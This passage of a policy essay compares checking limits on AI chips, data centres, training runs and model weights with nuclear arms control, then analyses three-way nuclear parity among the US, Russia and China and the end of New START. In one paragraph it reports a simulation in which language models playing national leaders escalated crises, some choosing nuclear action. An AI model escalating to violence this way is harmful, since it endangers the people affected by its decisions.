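This is a forecast from their theory, since AI was not one of the 29 cases. Their rules also excluded components such as microprocessors, on the grounds that a component is not a weapon, so the data provide little direct evidence about a limit on chips. The nuclear cases suggest why the choice of what to limit might matter. Nobody can tell from outside whether an enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material, but there are few such plants and they stand apart from most other activity, so states have let inspectors in. A limit on large AI data centres might resemble this case more than a limit on software would. But unlike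 an enrichment plant, one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army in the same hour.

### Chips and data centres

Five things have been candidates for AI's equivalent of the missile silo, something other countries could count and check. They differ a good deal in what an outsider could learn about them.

| What to count | What is visible from outside | What requires access | What a state would fear to reveal |
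|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip factories, some sales and shipments | How many chips a site holds, and whether anyone has altered them | Its reserves and its suppliers |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, power lines | The chips inside and the work they do | Targets for sabotage, and its customers' business |
| Large training runs | Little except power use | The number of operations, the data, the code | Its training methods |
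| Model weights | Nothing, unless the owner publishes them | Whether a file is the declared model | The model itself |
| Military AI systems | The drones or vehicles that carry them | The software and how it behaves | How to defeat the system |

A chip is more like a warhead than a silo because it is small, movable, and looks the same whatever it is computing. Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because very few factories can produce the most advanced ones. After that, buyers can hide where they go. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). A country can also rent chips abroad. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities that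 had sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services, so a count of the chips on Chinese soil would understate what China can use.

States without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the accounts. Baker notes that the original system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers to investigate suspicious places. Inspectors checking a register of AI chips would need similar powers, and the register would start with a large gap because companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips.

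A data centre is the closest equivalent in AI to a missile silo. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large systems. The biggest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Nobody can hide that much electrical equipment from a satellite, and a rival that knows a site's power supply can estimate how many chips the site could run at most.

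Pilz and colleagues also found that 75 percent of the computing power in their sample was in the United States and 15 percent in China. These shares are uncertain because the sample covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and depended largely on public reports, and Chinese owners have reasons not to publicise what they have. Construction since then may also have changed the balance. If the shares are roughly right, two governments have jurisdiction over most of the large sites. But private companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the sample, so those governments would have to open private property to foreign inspectors.

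Inspectors could estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power use, but they would learn very little about what it was computing. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At an average of 40 percent of that rate, 200,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. The same building might be used only to answer customers' questions on the other 364 days of the year. Missile silos were useful to count because they had one purpose. A ceiling on data centres would work the same way only if it were low enough to restrict ordinary commercial use as well.

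### Training runs, weights and military systems

A limit on training runs would restrict the process that produces more capable models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, over many rounds of computation, and the total number of operations roughly indicates how capable the model will be. Inspectors would need some record from the chips to check that total.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what developers declare about their training runs, and a lot of later work builds on it. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep the data, code and intermediate versions of the model from every large run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, rerun short pieces of the declared training, and check whether the fingerprints matched. If a chip held a fingerprint that matched no declared run,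 the developer would have to account for it.

Inspectors could check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company uses 1,000 of its 200,000 chips for a month, which is enough for a secret run of 10²⁴ operations. A random check of 600 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those 1,000. Under New START, inspectors could check ten missiles a year, which gave far less assurance against cheating on that scale. Random checks would lose this advantage if the 1,000 chips were in an undeclared warehouse.

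Weights are much worse to count. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. One copy is as good as a thousand, because its owner can make the rest at almost no cost. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy. Publishing the weights makes this problem permanent, and two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to such publication. Weights are also the most valuable thing a developer owns, so a state would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors access to them.

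A satellite photograph can show a row of drones, but not whether they need a human operator to choose their targets, and a software update can change that overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that nuclear verification worked because experts could check physical measurements against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal structure, but their methods do not yet give results that experts would generally accept as proof.

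Testing a military system's behaviour is difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them, in rare cases, chose violent or nuclear action. If a system does something dangerous once in a thousand crises, inspectors would need to run about 3,000 simulated crises for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Allowing that many tests would show a rival in detail how the system fights. The inspectors would also need proof that the version they tested was the one in service.

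### What Baker took from nuclear inspections

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to judge whether such problems were worse than those of nuclear arms control. He considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips, which mechanisms built into the chips would check. One rule he considered would require developers to stop training a model once it reached a certain level of hacking skill.

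Baker asked of each likely objection whether any nuclear agreement had overcome one at least as serious. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers disclosed their missile bases. Companies would fear for their code and data. Baker thought that inspection methods could be designed to reveal very little of either, and that states had already accepted the remaining risk of having foreigners close to secret equipment. He roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear energy. In response to the lack of precedents, he noted that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommended starting with a limited scheme that governments could expand quickly.

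Baker concluded that preparation could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed, but this depends on methods that did not exist when he wrote. He also acknowledged that governments would probably accept fewer burdens to control AI, because they considered its dangers less urgent. When the superpowers told each other where their bases were, each already feared destruction and could find most of the other's silos by satellite anyway. Each difficulty has a precedent, but states might not accept all of them together in an industry they expect to produce much of their economic growth.

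### Designs since 2023

In 2025 Baker and several colleagues published a fuller design, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Of its six layers, one is security features inside the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. If three independent layers each missed a violation 40 percent of the time, all three would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. In practice the failures might be connected, because a government that could silence a data centre's staff could probably also get someone to tamper with the monitoring devices.

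Unlike features inside the chips, attached devices could be added to chips already in use. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe a report produced entirely by an American chip, but attached devices could come from a manufacturer that both sides trust, or from two manufacturers, one for each side.

Many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, according to Baker and his colleagues, and in 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still described arms control as unprepared for AI. One of the simpler ones is further along. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could estimate which country a chip was in. The software can help catch smugglers, but it does not show what a chip is computing. Installing it is also optional for Nvidia's customers, so a state planning to cheat would not do it.

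Verification was easier to start in nuclear arms control than it would be in AI. When the superpowers negotiated SALT I, they had already been photographing each other's territory from space for years, for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Much of the equipment for checking AI would be useful mainly for an agreement, so somebody has to pay for it before knowing whether there will be one.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

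In November 2025, MIRI proposed specific limits for such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a twentieth of the operations that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the ban would cover every leading model of recent years. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored.

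To enforce these limits, governments would track chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move it to a declared site, where inspectors could check how it was used. The draft would also ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods.

At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest permitted without registration, would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. It could therefore carry out a run that ought to be monitored, but could hardly finish a banned one. Such a cluster needs only about 24 kilowatts, roughly what three or four electric cars draw while charging at home, so no satellite would find it. The draft therefore has to rely on records of chip production and sales, whereas the 1972 agreements could rely on photographs.

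Someone who wanted to cheat would need many small clusters or one large hidden one. Training a model with 10²⁴ operations in six months takes about 160 H100s, which draw 240 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A cluster that size would be far easier to hide than a missile submarine, but unless training methods improved, it would produce a model well behind those that companies had already released by 2025.

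### Falling compute requirements

The most serious technical objection to counting compute is that training methods have improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

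| Compute needed halves every | Operations needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 × 10²³ | 18 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 5 months | 4 × 10²² | 2 months |

At the central estimate, a small unregistered cluster could train a model in seven months that had been out of its reach two years earlier. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall this quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough, and better engineering can lower that figure somewhat, but it does not halve every eight months.

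Baker's answer was that an agreement should lower its thresholds as methods improve. States could easily write that into a treaty, but each reduction would bring more sites under inspection, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous AI. If the limit on unregistered clusters had to fall by a factor of eight in two years, it would drop from 16 H100s to two, and inspectors would be visiting university departments. MIRI's proposed ban on research into efficiency is meant to prevent this, but it gives inspectors a much harder job, because researchers can work out an idea on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips.

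Some evidence suggests that small clusters gain less than the table implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements from the same period and found that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, and that progress for small models was much slower than earlier estimates had suggested. If so, better methods mostly help people who already have a great deal of compute, whom inspectors can find. Both studies cover the initial training of language models up to 2023. Developers have since put much more compute into later stages of training and into letting a model work longer on each question, and it is less clear how fast those are becoming more efficient.

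AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also raises the possibility that large amounts of compute will stop being the main route to better models. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has worried that this approach will fail to produce rapid breakthroughs. In that case, countries could comply fully with a treaty, with every chip accounted for, and it would still not limit AI capabilities as intended. SALT I had a mild version of this problem because it did not cover MIRVs.

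### Objections to counting AI at all

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap. A model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. In their view countries compete over chip-hours, weights, engineers and electricity, and none of these can be inspected or capped. (They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing these points, from a conversation with one of them.)

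The point about the legal brief is right and is a strong argument against limiting particular uses of a general model. The claim about chip-hours is too sweeping, because electricity is one of the most closely metered goods in any economy and chips can in principle record the work they do.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires chips to be traceable. They want the United States and its allies to use strict export controls to deny China advanced chips, and cite estimates that control over the supply could last another five to ten years. Officials enforcing those controls have to know who buys chips and where the chips end up, which is much of what treaty inspectors would have to know. The smuggling cases count against both policies, but more heavily against a treaty. Export controls that miss a tenth of the chips still slow China down, whereas a treaty that missed the same share might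 collapse, because each government would wonder what the other was doing with the missing chips.

They also expect Beijing to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. That would be a good reason to refuse an agreement without reliable checks, but a weaker reason to refuse one with them, because the monitoring state in Coe and Vaynman's model does not have to trust its rival.

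A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval reprinted in Russian, argues that nuclear history can inspire AI governance but doesn't offer a template for it. One reason is that governments can track nuclear material far better than the components of AI. Like Kissinger and Allison, the essay also cites fast-moving private companies, and it notes that nuclear technology has fairly narrow uses while AI is entering almost every industry. Digi24's Romanian summary, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

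This seems plainly correct for weights and algorithms, but the difference is smaller for chips. Uranium ore is found in many countries, while the machines and factories that make the best chips are in a handful of places, mostly in the United States and allied countries. But plutonium is radioactive, and inspectors can detect traces of it long after someone has moved it. If a chip disappears between the factory and a declared data centre, it leaves no such trace, and inspectors have only paperwork and informants to help them find it. A chip mounted for use is also only about as large as a book, and a company has ordinary commercial reasons to own thousands.

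The essay notes that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built the bomb despite the effort to stop them. Good accounting for nuclear material was not enough by itself, but it was worth having because it made secret programmes slower and riskier. A chip register might be worth having for the same reason, even if a determined government could evade it for a while. How long such evasion would be acceptable depends on how much a hidden project could achieve before anyone responded, which is as uncertain as the speed of an intelligence recursion.

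Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, such as AI, states could restrict what others do with them instead of what they own, and watch for the effects. The Shenzhen agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions is a rule of this kind, and it requires no counting and exposes no code. But a foreign government would probably learn of a violation only after the decision was carried out, and perhaps not even then, since an attack ordered by a machine can look exactly like one ordered by an officer.

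## Why three nuclear powers cannot all have parity

A limit that everyone can check must still set a number for each country. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually settled on equal numbers, so neither was outnumbered. If a third country joins them with an equal force, each country faces two others whose combined force is twice its own. China may become that third country. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites Pentagon estimates that China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now and could have 1,000 by 2030.

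### The proof

Suppose that each of three states wants at least as many warheads as its two rivals have together. If the three forces are *a*, *b* and *c*, the states require

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*,

*b* ≥ *a* + *c*,

*c* ≥ *a* + *b*.

The left sides add up to *a* + *b* + *c*, the total number of warheads. The right sides add up to twice that, because each force appears in two of them. The total must therefore be at least twice itself. Since no state can have fewer than zero warheads, this is possible only if all three have none. With two states, the requirements are *a* ≥ *b* and *b* ≥ *a*, which any two equal forces meet.

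The problem arises even if only two of the three states demand arsenals as large as the other two combined. If *a* is at least *b* + *c*, and *b* is at least *a* + *c*, then *a* must be at least *a* + 2*c*, so *c* has to be zero. If Washington and Moscow each insisted on matching everyone else combined, any Chinese arsenal, however small, would make it impossible for both to succeed. During the Cold War they could ignore this, because each had over 20,000 warheads at its peak and the smaller nuclear powers had a few hundred at most.

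A state might settle for a fraction of its rivals' combined arsenal. The largest fraction that every state can have at once is half with three states, a quarter with five, and a ninth with ten.

If Russia and China fought as one side, the United States could match them with 3,100 warheads against 1,550 for each of them. But Russia and China would each have to accept half the American number and trust the other to make up the difference. In *Optimal Deterrence*, James Acton expects both to reject the claim that a larger American force was only for deterring them jointly, and to see it as an attempt to gain superiority over each of them.

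### Krepinevich's 3,100 warheads

In a Hudson Institute essay, Andrew Krepinevich imagines China building up to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States and Russia each. American planners might then want 3,100, to match both rivals combined. Russian planners would probably want the same, and China would not want to give up the parity it had just gained. Krepinevich fears a race in which all three keep pursuing parity and none reaches it.

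Krepinevich also gets to 3,100 from McNamara's figure of 400 surviving weapons to deter one rival. Suppose an American force of 1,550 is just large enough to leave 400 after a surprise attack. If China attacked and the United States fired all 400 in reply, it would have nothing left to deter Russia. To deter both, it would need 800 survivors, and so arguably twice the original force, or 3,100. He thinks it close to fantasy to expect either rival to stay at 1,550 while the United States doubled its arsenal.

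Both calculations give 3,100, but they use different standards. Three states cannot all match their rivals combined, but they can all keep 400 surviving warheads for each rival, because one state's surviving warheads do not reduce another's. The number each state needs grows with the number of rivals.

| Number of equal nuclear powers | Each state's force as a share of its rivals' combined forces | Survivors needed at 400 per rival | Force needed if a first strike destroys half |
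|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 percent | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 50 percent | 800 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 25 percent | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 11 percent | 3,600 | 7,200 |

The doubling in Krepinevich's example depends on his assumption that 1,550 warheads are only just enough. If an attack destroys 74 percent of them, 400 survive. If it destroys 48 percent or less, at least 800 survive, and the United States needs no more warheads than it has.

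Destroying that many would be hard. Planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo to be confident of destroying it, according to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026). The United States has 400 land-based missiles, each with one warhead, and another 50 empty silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. An attack on all 450 silos would use 900 warheads to destroy 400.

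Submarines at sea would survive such an attack. An American missile submarine has 20 working tubes, and its missiles carry four or five warheads on average, so each boat carries about 90. Carrying 800 warheads would take nine boats at sea, which would be difficult with a fleet of 14. If every missile carried the maximum of eight warheads, five boats could carry 800. Krepinevich accepts that submarines are very hard to find, but points out that they have to return to port, where they are vulnerable.

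It is also unclear whether the United States needs 800 surviving weapons to deter an attack. If 400 survive, they could destroy whichever rival attacked, so each rival has to assume they would be used against it. The second 400 matter once deterrence has failed, when the United States has retaliated against one rival and the other might exploit American weakness. That danger is real, but a government could reasonably prepare for it less fully than for the first attack.

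Krepinevich adds that the three countries would need forces of different sizes even if each wanted only to be able to retaliate. Russia has fewer people and a smaller economy than the United States or China, so it would need the most weapons to threaten both with comparable destruction. He doubts that Washington or Beijing would accept that reasoning. The second-strike standard therefore avoids the impossibility shown in the proof, but the three countries may still disagree about how many weapons each should have.

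### Crises with a bystander

A third power can make a first strike less attractive, because the attacker uses up weapons it may need against the power that stayed out. Krepinevich thinks fear of being struck first could outweigh this. An American president who believed a Chinese attack was imminent would have more to lose by waiting, because the attack would destroy weapons that deter both Russia and China. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a first strike could destroy. If most of a state's weapons would survive on submarines at sea, it loses little by waiting, while an attacker still has to use hundreds of warheads.

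More nuclear powers could follow. Krepinevich worries that India may respond to China's build-up and Pakistan to India's, and that American allies such as Japan and South Korea may want their own nuclear weapons if they trust American protection less. Petrovics (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, warns that proliferation could cascade through regions if countries that have so far chosen not to acquire nuclear weapons change their minds.

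Krepinevich tentatively suggests that high warhead limits might discourage newcomers. With a limit of 1,550, India or Pakistan might think great-power status was within reach, whereas the 6,000 allowed by START I would look unattainable. But China would have to build about ten times its present arsenal to reach 6,000, and each of the three powers would then face 12,000 warheads held by the other two. Discouraging possible future rivals seems too small a benefit to justify this.

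### Aiming at two arsenals

Acton argues that the United States already has enough survivable weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on any rival or combination of rivals. He attributes the pressure for more to counterforce, the practice of targeting an enemy's missiles, submarines, bombers and command posts, mainly to limit the damage the United States would suffer. The number of these targets largely determines how many warheads American war plans require. When China had few weapons, planners could treat it as a minor addition to a war with Russia, but now they want to be able to fight both countries at once.

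Satellite images from 2021 showed China building about 230 new silos. To target each silo with two warheads, the United States would need 460, almost a third of the 1,550 that New START allowed. It might have to target empty silos too, since it could not be sure which ones were empty.

A simplified example shows why three states cannot all meet this standard. Suppose that each state keeps 1,500 warheads in 500 silos, three to a missile, and that an attacker needs two warheads for each silo. A state with one rival needs 1,000 warheads to target every silo, so two states could both plan such attacks, dangerous as that would be. A state with two rivals needs 2,000, which is more than it has. If all three states double their forces, each has 3,000 warheads but needs 4,000, and they will still fall short however much they build.

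In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) reject the demand for more warheads. They draw on a June 2023 speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined total to deter them. According to *America Doesn’t Need More Missiles*, Fetter's summary of the article, they would have the United States aim at an enemy's economic, industrial and other societal infrastructure instead of its nuclear and other military forces. That would take far fewer missiles, and they argue it would also deter more convincingly and make nuclear war less likely.

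American policy is an obstacle to this. An Atlantic Council paper notes that the United States does not allow itself to deter by threatening civilian populations and infrastructure, and calls this rule a hidden reason it needs such a large arsenal. Acton's own later proposal is closer to existing policy. He would target only conventional forces and the industry that supports a war, which the United States almost certainly targets already. He would not target enemy nuclear forces, command systems or leaders.

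In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), Weaver makes the opposing case that the United States may need to deploy more warheads to deter large-scale conventional and nuclear attacks, as well as limited nuclear use, by either rival or both. Supporters of counterforce also argue that American promises to allies depend on it. Estonia might doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war on its behalf unless the United States could expect to survive one. According to Acton and Panda, critics answer that allies' doubts come from a lack of trust in Washington, and that more warheads are unlikely to restore that trust.

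Acton and Panda find it hard to decide between these schools on the evidence, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in more than eighty years and there have been few crises in which one plausibly might have. But the parity problem depends on which school governments follow. If they size their forces by what would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate, three of them can accept equal ceilings or even unequal ones. If the United States insists on being able to attack both rivals' arsenals, it cannot accept equality with each of them, and they will not accept its superiority.

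### Whether the three are racing

Matthew Kroenig, in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), finds little evidence that the three countries had built weapons in response to one another since the Cold War, as they would have if the arithmetic of parity determined policy. The United States decided to replace its missiles, submarines and bombers because they were wearing out, and Russia began its own modernisation before the United States or China had started to build up. Russia has many more short-range nuclear weapons than the United States, which has not tried to match them.

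Kroenig gives several reasons why states do not always respond to changes in a rival's arsenal. China was content with a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers built thousands of weapons. France and North Korea could not afford to match their rivals. China's leaders also wanted tight central control of warheads, which made it harder to put them on submarines. And a government may build for its own reasons. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, complained of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

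There are exceptions. The United States put low-yield warheads on some submarine missiles partly in response to Russia's short-range arsenal, and Russia seems to have developed its more exotic weapons because it worried about American missile defences. Kroenig's evidence also comes from years when New START and earlier treaties limited both countries' long-range forces. Those treaties may partly explain why the two countries did not race to build such weapons, in which case the lack of a race is weak evidence of what would happen without treaties.

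China's build-up is harder to explain. Kroenig considers four possibilities. China may fear that an American first strike and missile defences could together disarm it. It may be adopting counterforce itself. It may want a larger arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Or Xi Jinping may think that a great power should have great nuclear forces.

Kroenig doubts the first explanation because the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, some twenty years before the build-up, and because silos are easy to target. Neither objection rules it out. China may be preparing for defences that the United States might build over the next twenty years. Silos can protect a deterrent by forcing an attacker to use two warheads on each. The Pentagon also reports that China now keeps part of its force on high alert, with warheads on the missiles, so it could launch some before they were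 hit. But the other three explanations fit the silos at least as well, and if any of them is right, American restraint might do little to slow the build-up.

Acton and Panda, writing in July 2026, think a three-way arms race is likely. They expect the United States to load reserve warheads onto its missiles, Russia to do the same, and China to continue its build-up and perhaps enlarge it. The United States would then need still more warheads to meet its counterforce requirements. Kroenig also expects the United States to expand its arsenal, but he thinks a race would be better than a failure of deterrence. He points out that China has no history of seeking parity, so its response is uncertain.

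The United States could come close to Krepinevich's 3,100 with warheads it already has. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the country could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines, and that up to 800 weapons are available for its bombers. Acton estimates a smaller total increase of about 1,000. Loading the bombers could take only days or weeks, but the submarines would take many months and the land-based missiles longer. Russia could offset much of the American increase by adding perhaps 600 to 700 warheads to its missiles and hundreds of weapons to its bombers.

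Once the reserves ran out, the United States would struggle to build new warheads quickly. It plans to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, and many regard even that goal as aspirational. At that rate, 1,550 new warheads would take more than 19 years. Krepinevich expects modernised American forces to give Beijing and Moscow more reason to negotiate. According to another Atlantic Council paper, however, a build-up would give Washington no bargaining leverage in the near term, and it should pursue arms control now.

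### How New START ended

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, not because of a dispute over China, and never resumed them. Later that year, with the treaty close to expiring, President Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. He also tried and failed to bring China into the talks. In early 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years.

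In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks would have to involve Britain and France. Russia stopped sharing data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. American officials later judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

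In September 2025, Russia offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea. The Federation of American Scientists writes that he apparently never responded before the deadline, while the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says he turned the offer down. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. As of July, neither country was known to have exceeded the treaty's limits, according to Acton and Panda.

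The war in Ukraine best explains why New START stopped working in 2023. Russian officials have since said they will not discuss nuclear weapons separately from the wider relationship with Washington. The war could have done the same damage even if China had built no missile silos. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended hopes of ratifying SALT II at a time when only two nuclear powers mattered.

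Russian violations also contributed. The banned missile that ended the INF Treaty gave American critics a strong argument against relying on Moscow, and in 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called Biden's extension of New START naive. The missile dispute began between the United States and Russia, but its consequences extended to China, because the end of the treaty allowed the United States to deploy conventional missiles against China in Asia.

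Missile defence affects all three powers. Trump plans to build Golden Dome to shield the United States against any aerial attack, and the Kremlin has threatened to enlarge its forces in response. China has the same incentive, and neither country has much reason to accept a permanent ceiling while American defences are unrestricted. But Russia was willing to keep New START's ceilings for another year, so Golden Dome did not make a short extension impossible.

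The 2025 offer is the best evidence that a third power mattered. Russia did not make it conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, or on British and French participation. Washington let the offer lapse and demanded that China take part. American officials had been preparing this argument since at least June 2024, when Pranay Vaddi, a senior White House official, said that the growth of adversaries' arsenals might require the United States to deploy more warheads within a few years.

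This evidence is limited because the offer came without inspections or data, which gave Washington another reason to hesitate. A government that disliked all ceilings could also have used China as an excuse. Acton wrote in 2025 that Washington had not begun to consider what it would concede to get an agreement with Beijing. Continued restraint after February suggests that tripolarity does not immediately lead to an open race, but a few months is a short test because most of the possible increases take many months or years.

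### What the three governments want

The United States deploys about 1,800 warheads and has nearly 2,000 more in storage, according to Acton and Panda. (The deployed figure can exceed New START's limit of 1,550 without a violation, partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) Russia's arsenal is probably a few hundred warheads larger. China had just over 600 warheads in 2024, most of them for missiles that could reach the United States, though it normally keeps few of them on those missiles.

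Washington wants a limit that includes China because China's arsenal is the one growing. It grew by about 100 warheads a year from 2020 to 2024, and at that rate it would pass 1,550 around 2034. An agreement with Russia alone would limit American forces while China's kept growing.

Beijing has traditionally held that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. On the day New START expired, a Chinese spokesman repeated that China's forces were not on the same level as theirs and that it would not join disarmament talks for the time being. In November, Trump told Fox News that China had said it would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,800, roughly three times China's total in 2024. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing was asking for much less than parity. But Russia would then have more than twice as many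 warheads as the United States unless it made similar cuts.

Moscow wants Britain and France to take part in arms control talks because they are American allies. Together they have about 500 warheads, so counting their arsenals would add roughly an eighth to the American total. Both resist, arguing, as China does, that their arsenals are too small to belong in such talks. If Moscow insists on including them, China's refusal also becomes harder to criticise, since China has only somewhat more warheads than the two combined.

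According to Brookings, Washington cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China would not accept limits that kept their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. Equal ceilings for all three would therefore have no "stable resting point".

As stated, these demands can be met together. Suppose that the United States and Russia could each have 1,550 warheads, China 600, and Britain and France 500 together. China would not match the United States, and the Russian and Chinese total of 2,150 would slightly exceed the Western total of 2,050. But these limits fail for other reasons. China would have to sign a treaty that limited it to less than two-fifths of the superpowers' level, which Acton thinks it would refuse even though it lived with a much smaller force for decades. And if the United States kept its counterforce plans, it would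 need more than 1,550 warheads.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three. In a joint "declaration towards peace", they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. The declaration set no limits and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), included no steps towards setting any.

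Most of this had precedents. The same three governments, with Britain and France, had endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, in a statement that went further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010, but without tangible results on arms control. China and the United States discussed arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

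In his published remarks, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but did not repeat the condition that the other two powers must cut deeply first. The omission may have signaled a change in position, or Xi may only have been polite as the host. Trump gave his account of the demand for 2,000 weapons the same morning, so it would be unwise to read the omission as a concession.

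None of the three powers proposed numbers to negotiate at the summit, so it did not test whether they could agree on any. It does show that China will discuss nuclear risks with both rivals while it is still expanding its arsenal. China gives up little in such a dialogue, because it does not have to accept a ceiling or admit that its arsenal is now comparable to theirs.

### A shared ceiling of 700 launchers

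The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *From declaration to feasibility* considers a voluntary limit of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers for each of the three powers, the same limit as in New START. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it puts a missile in every launcher. All three could therefore accept the same limit, which would not make China formally inferior or require anyone to make immediate cuts.

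An equal ceiling of 700 launchers per country solves the problem of status better than the problem of combined forces. Russia and China together could still have 1,400 launchers against America's 700, which would trouble anyone committed to counterforce. But China would have fewer than 700 for some time. Washington might accept the ceiling for a few years, since the commitment would be voluntary and it could leave if China approached the limit.

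ECFR warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification. Satellites would help, but they cannot show whether a silo contains a missile. If Lewis is right, the three powers could count every Chinese silo as full and still find China below the limit. The Federation of American Scientists describes proposals for counting mobile launchers too, in which states would cooperate with each other's satellite monitoring instead of admitting inspectors.

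A more serious gap is that a launcher limit doesn't cap warheads. Seven hundred missiles with three warheads each would carry 2,100, and China has a missile that may carry up to ten. The SALT I freeze on launchers had the same weakness, and both superpowers used it to add thousands of warheads. A launcher limit would slow a new race mainly if expansion depended on building missiles, but the United States and Russia can expand faster by loading more warheads onto the missiles they already have.

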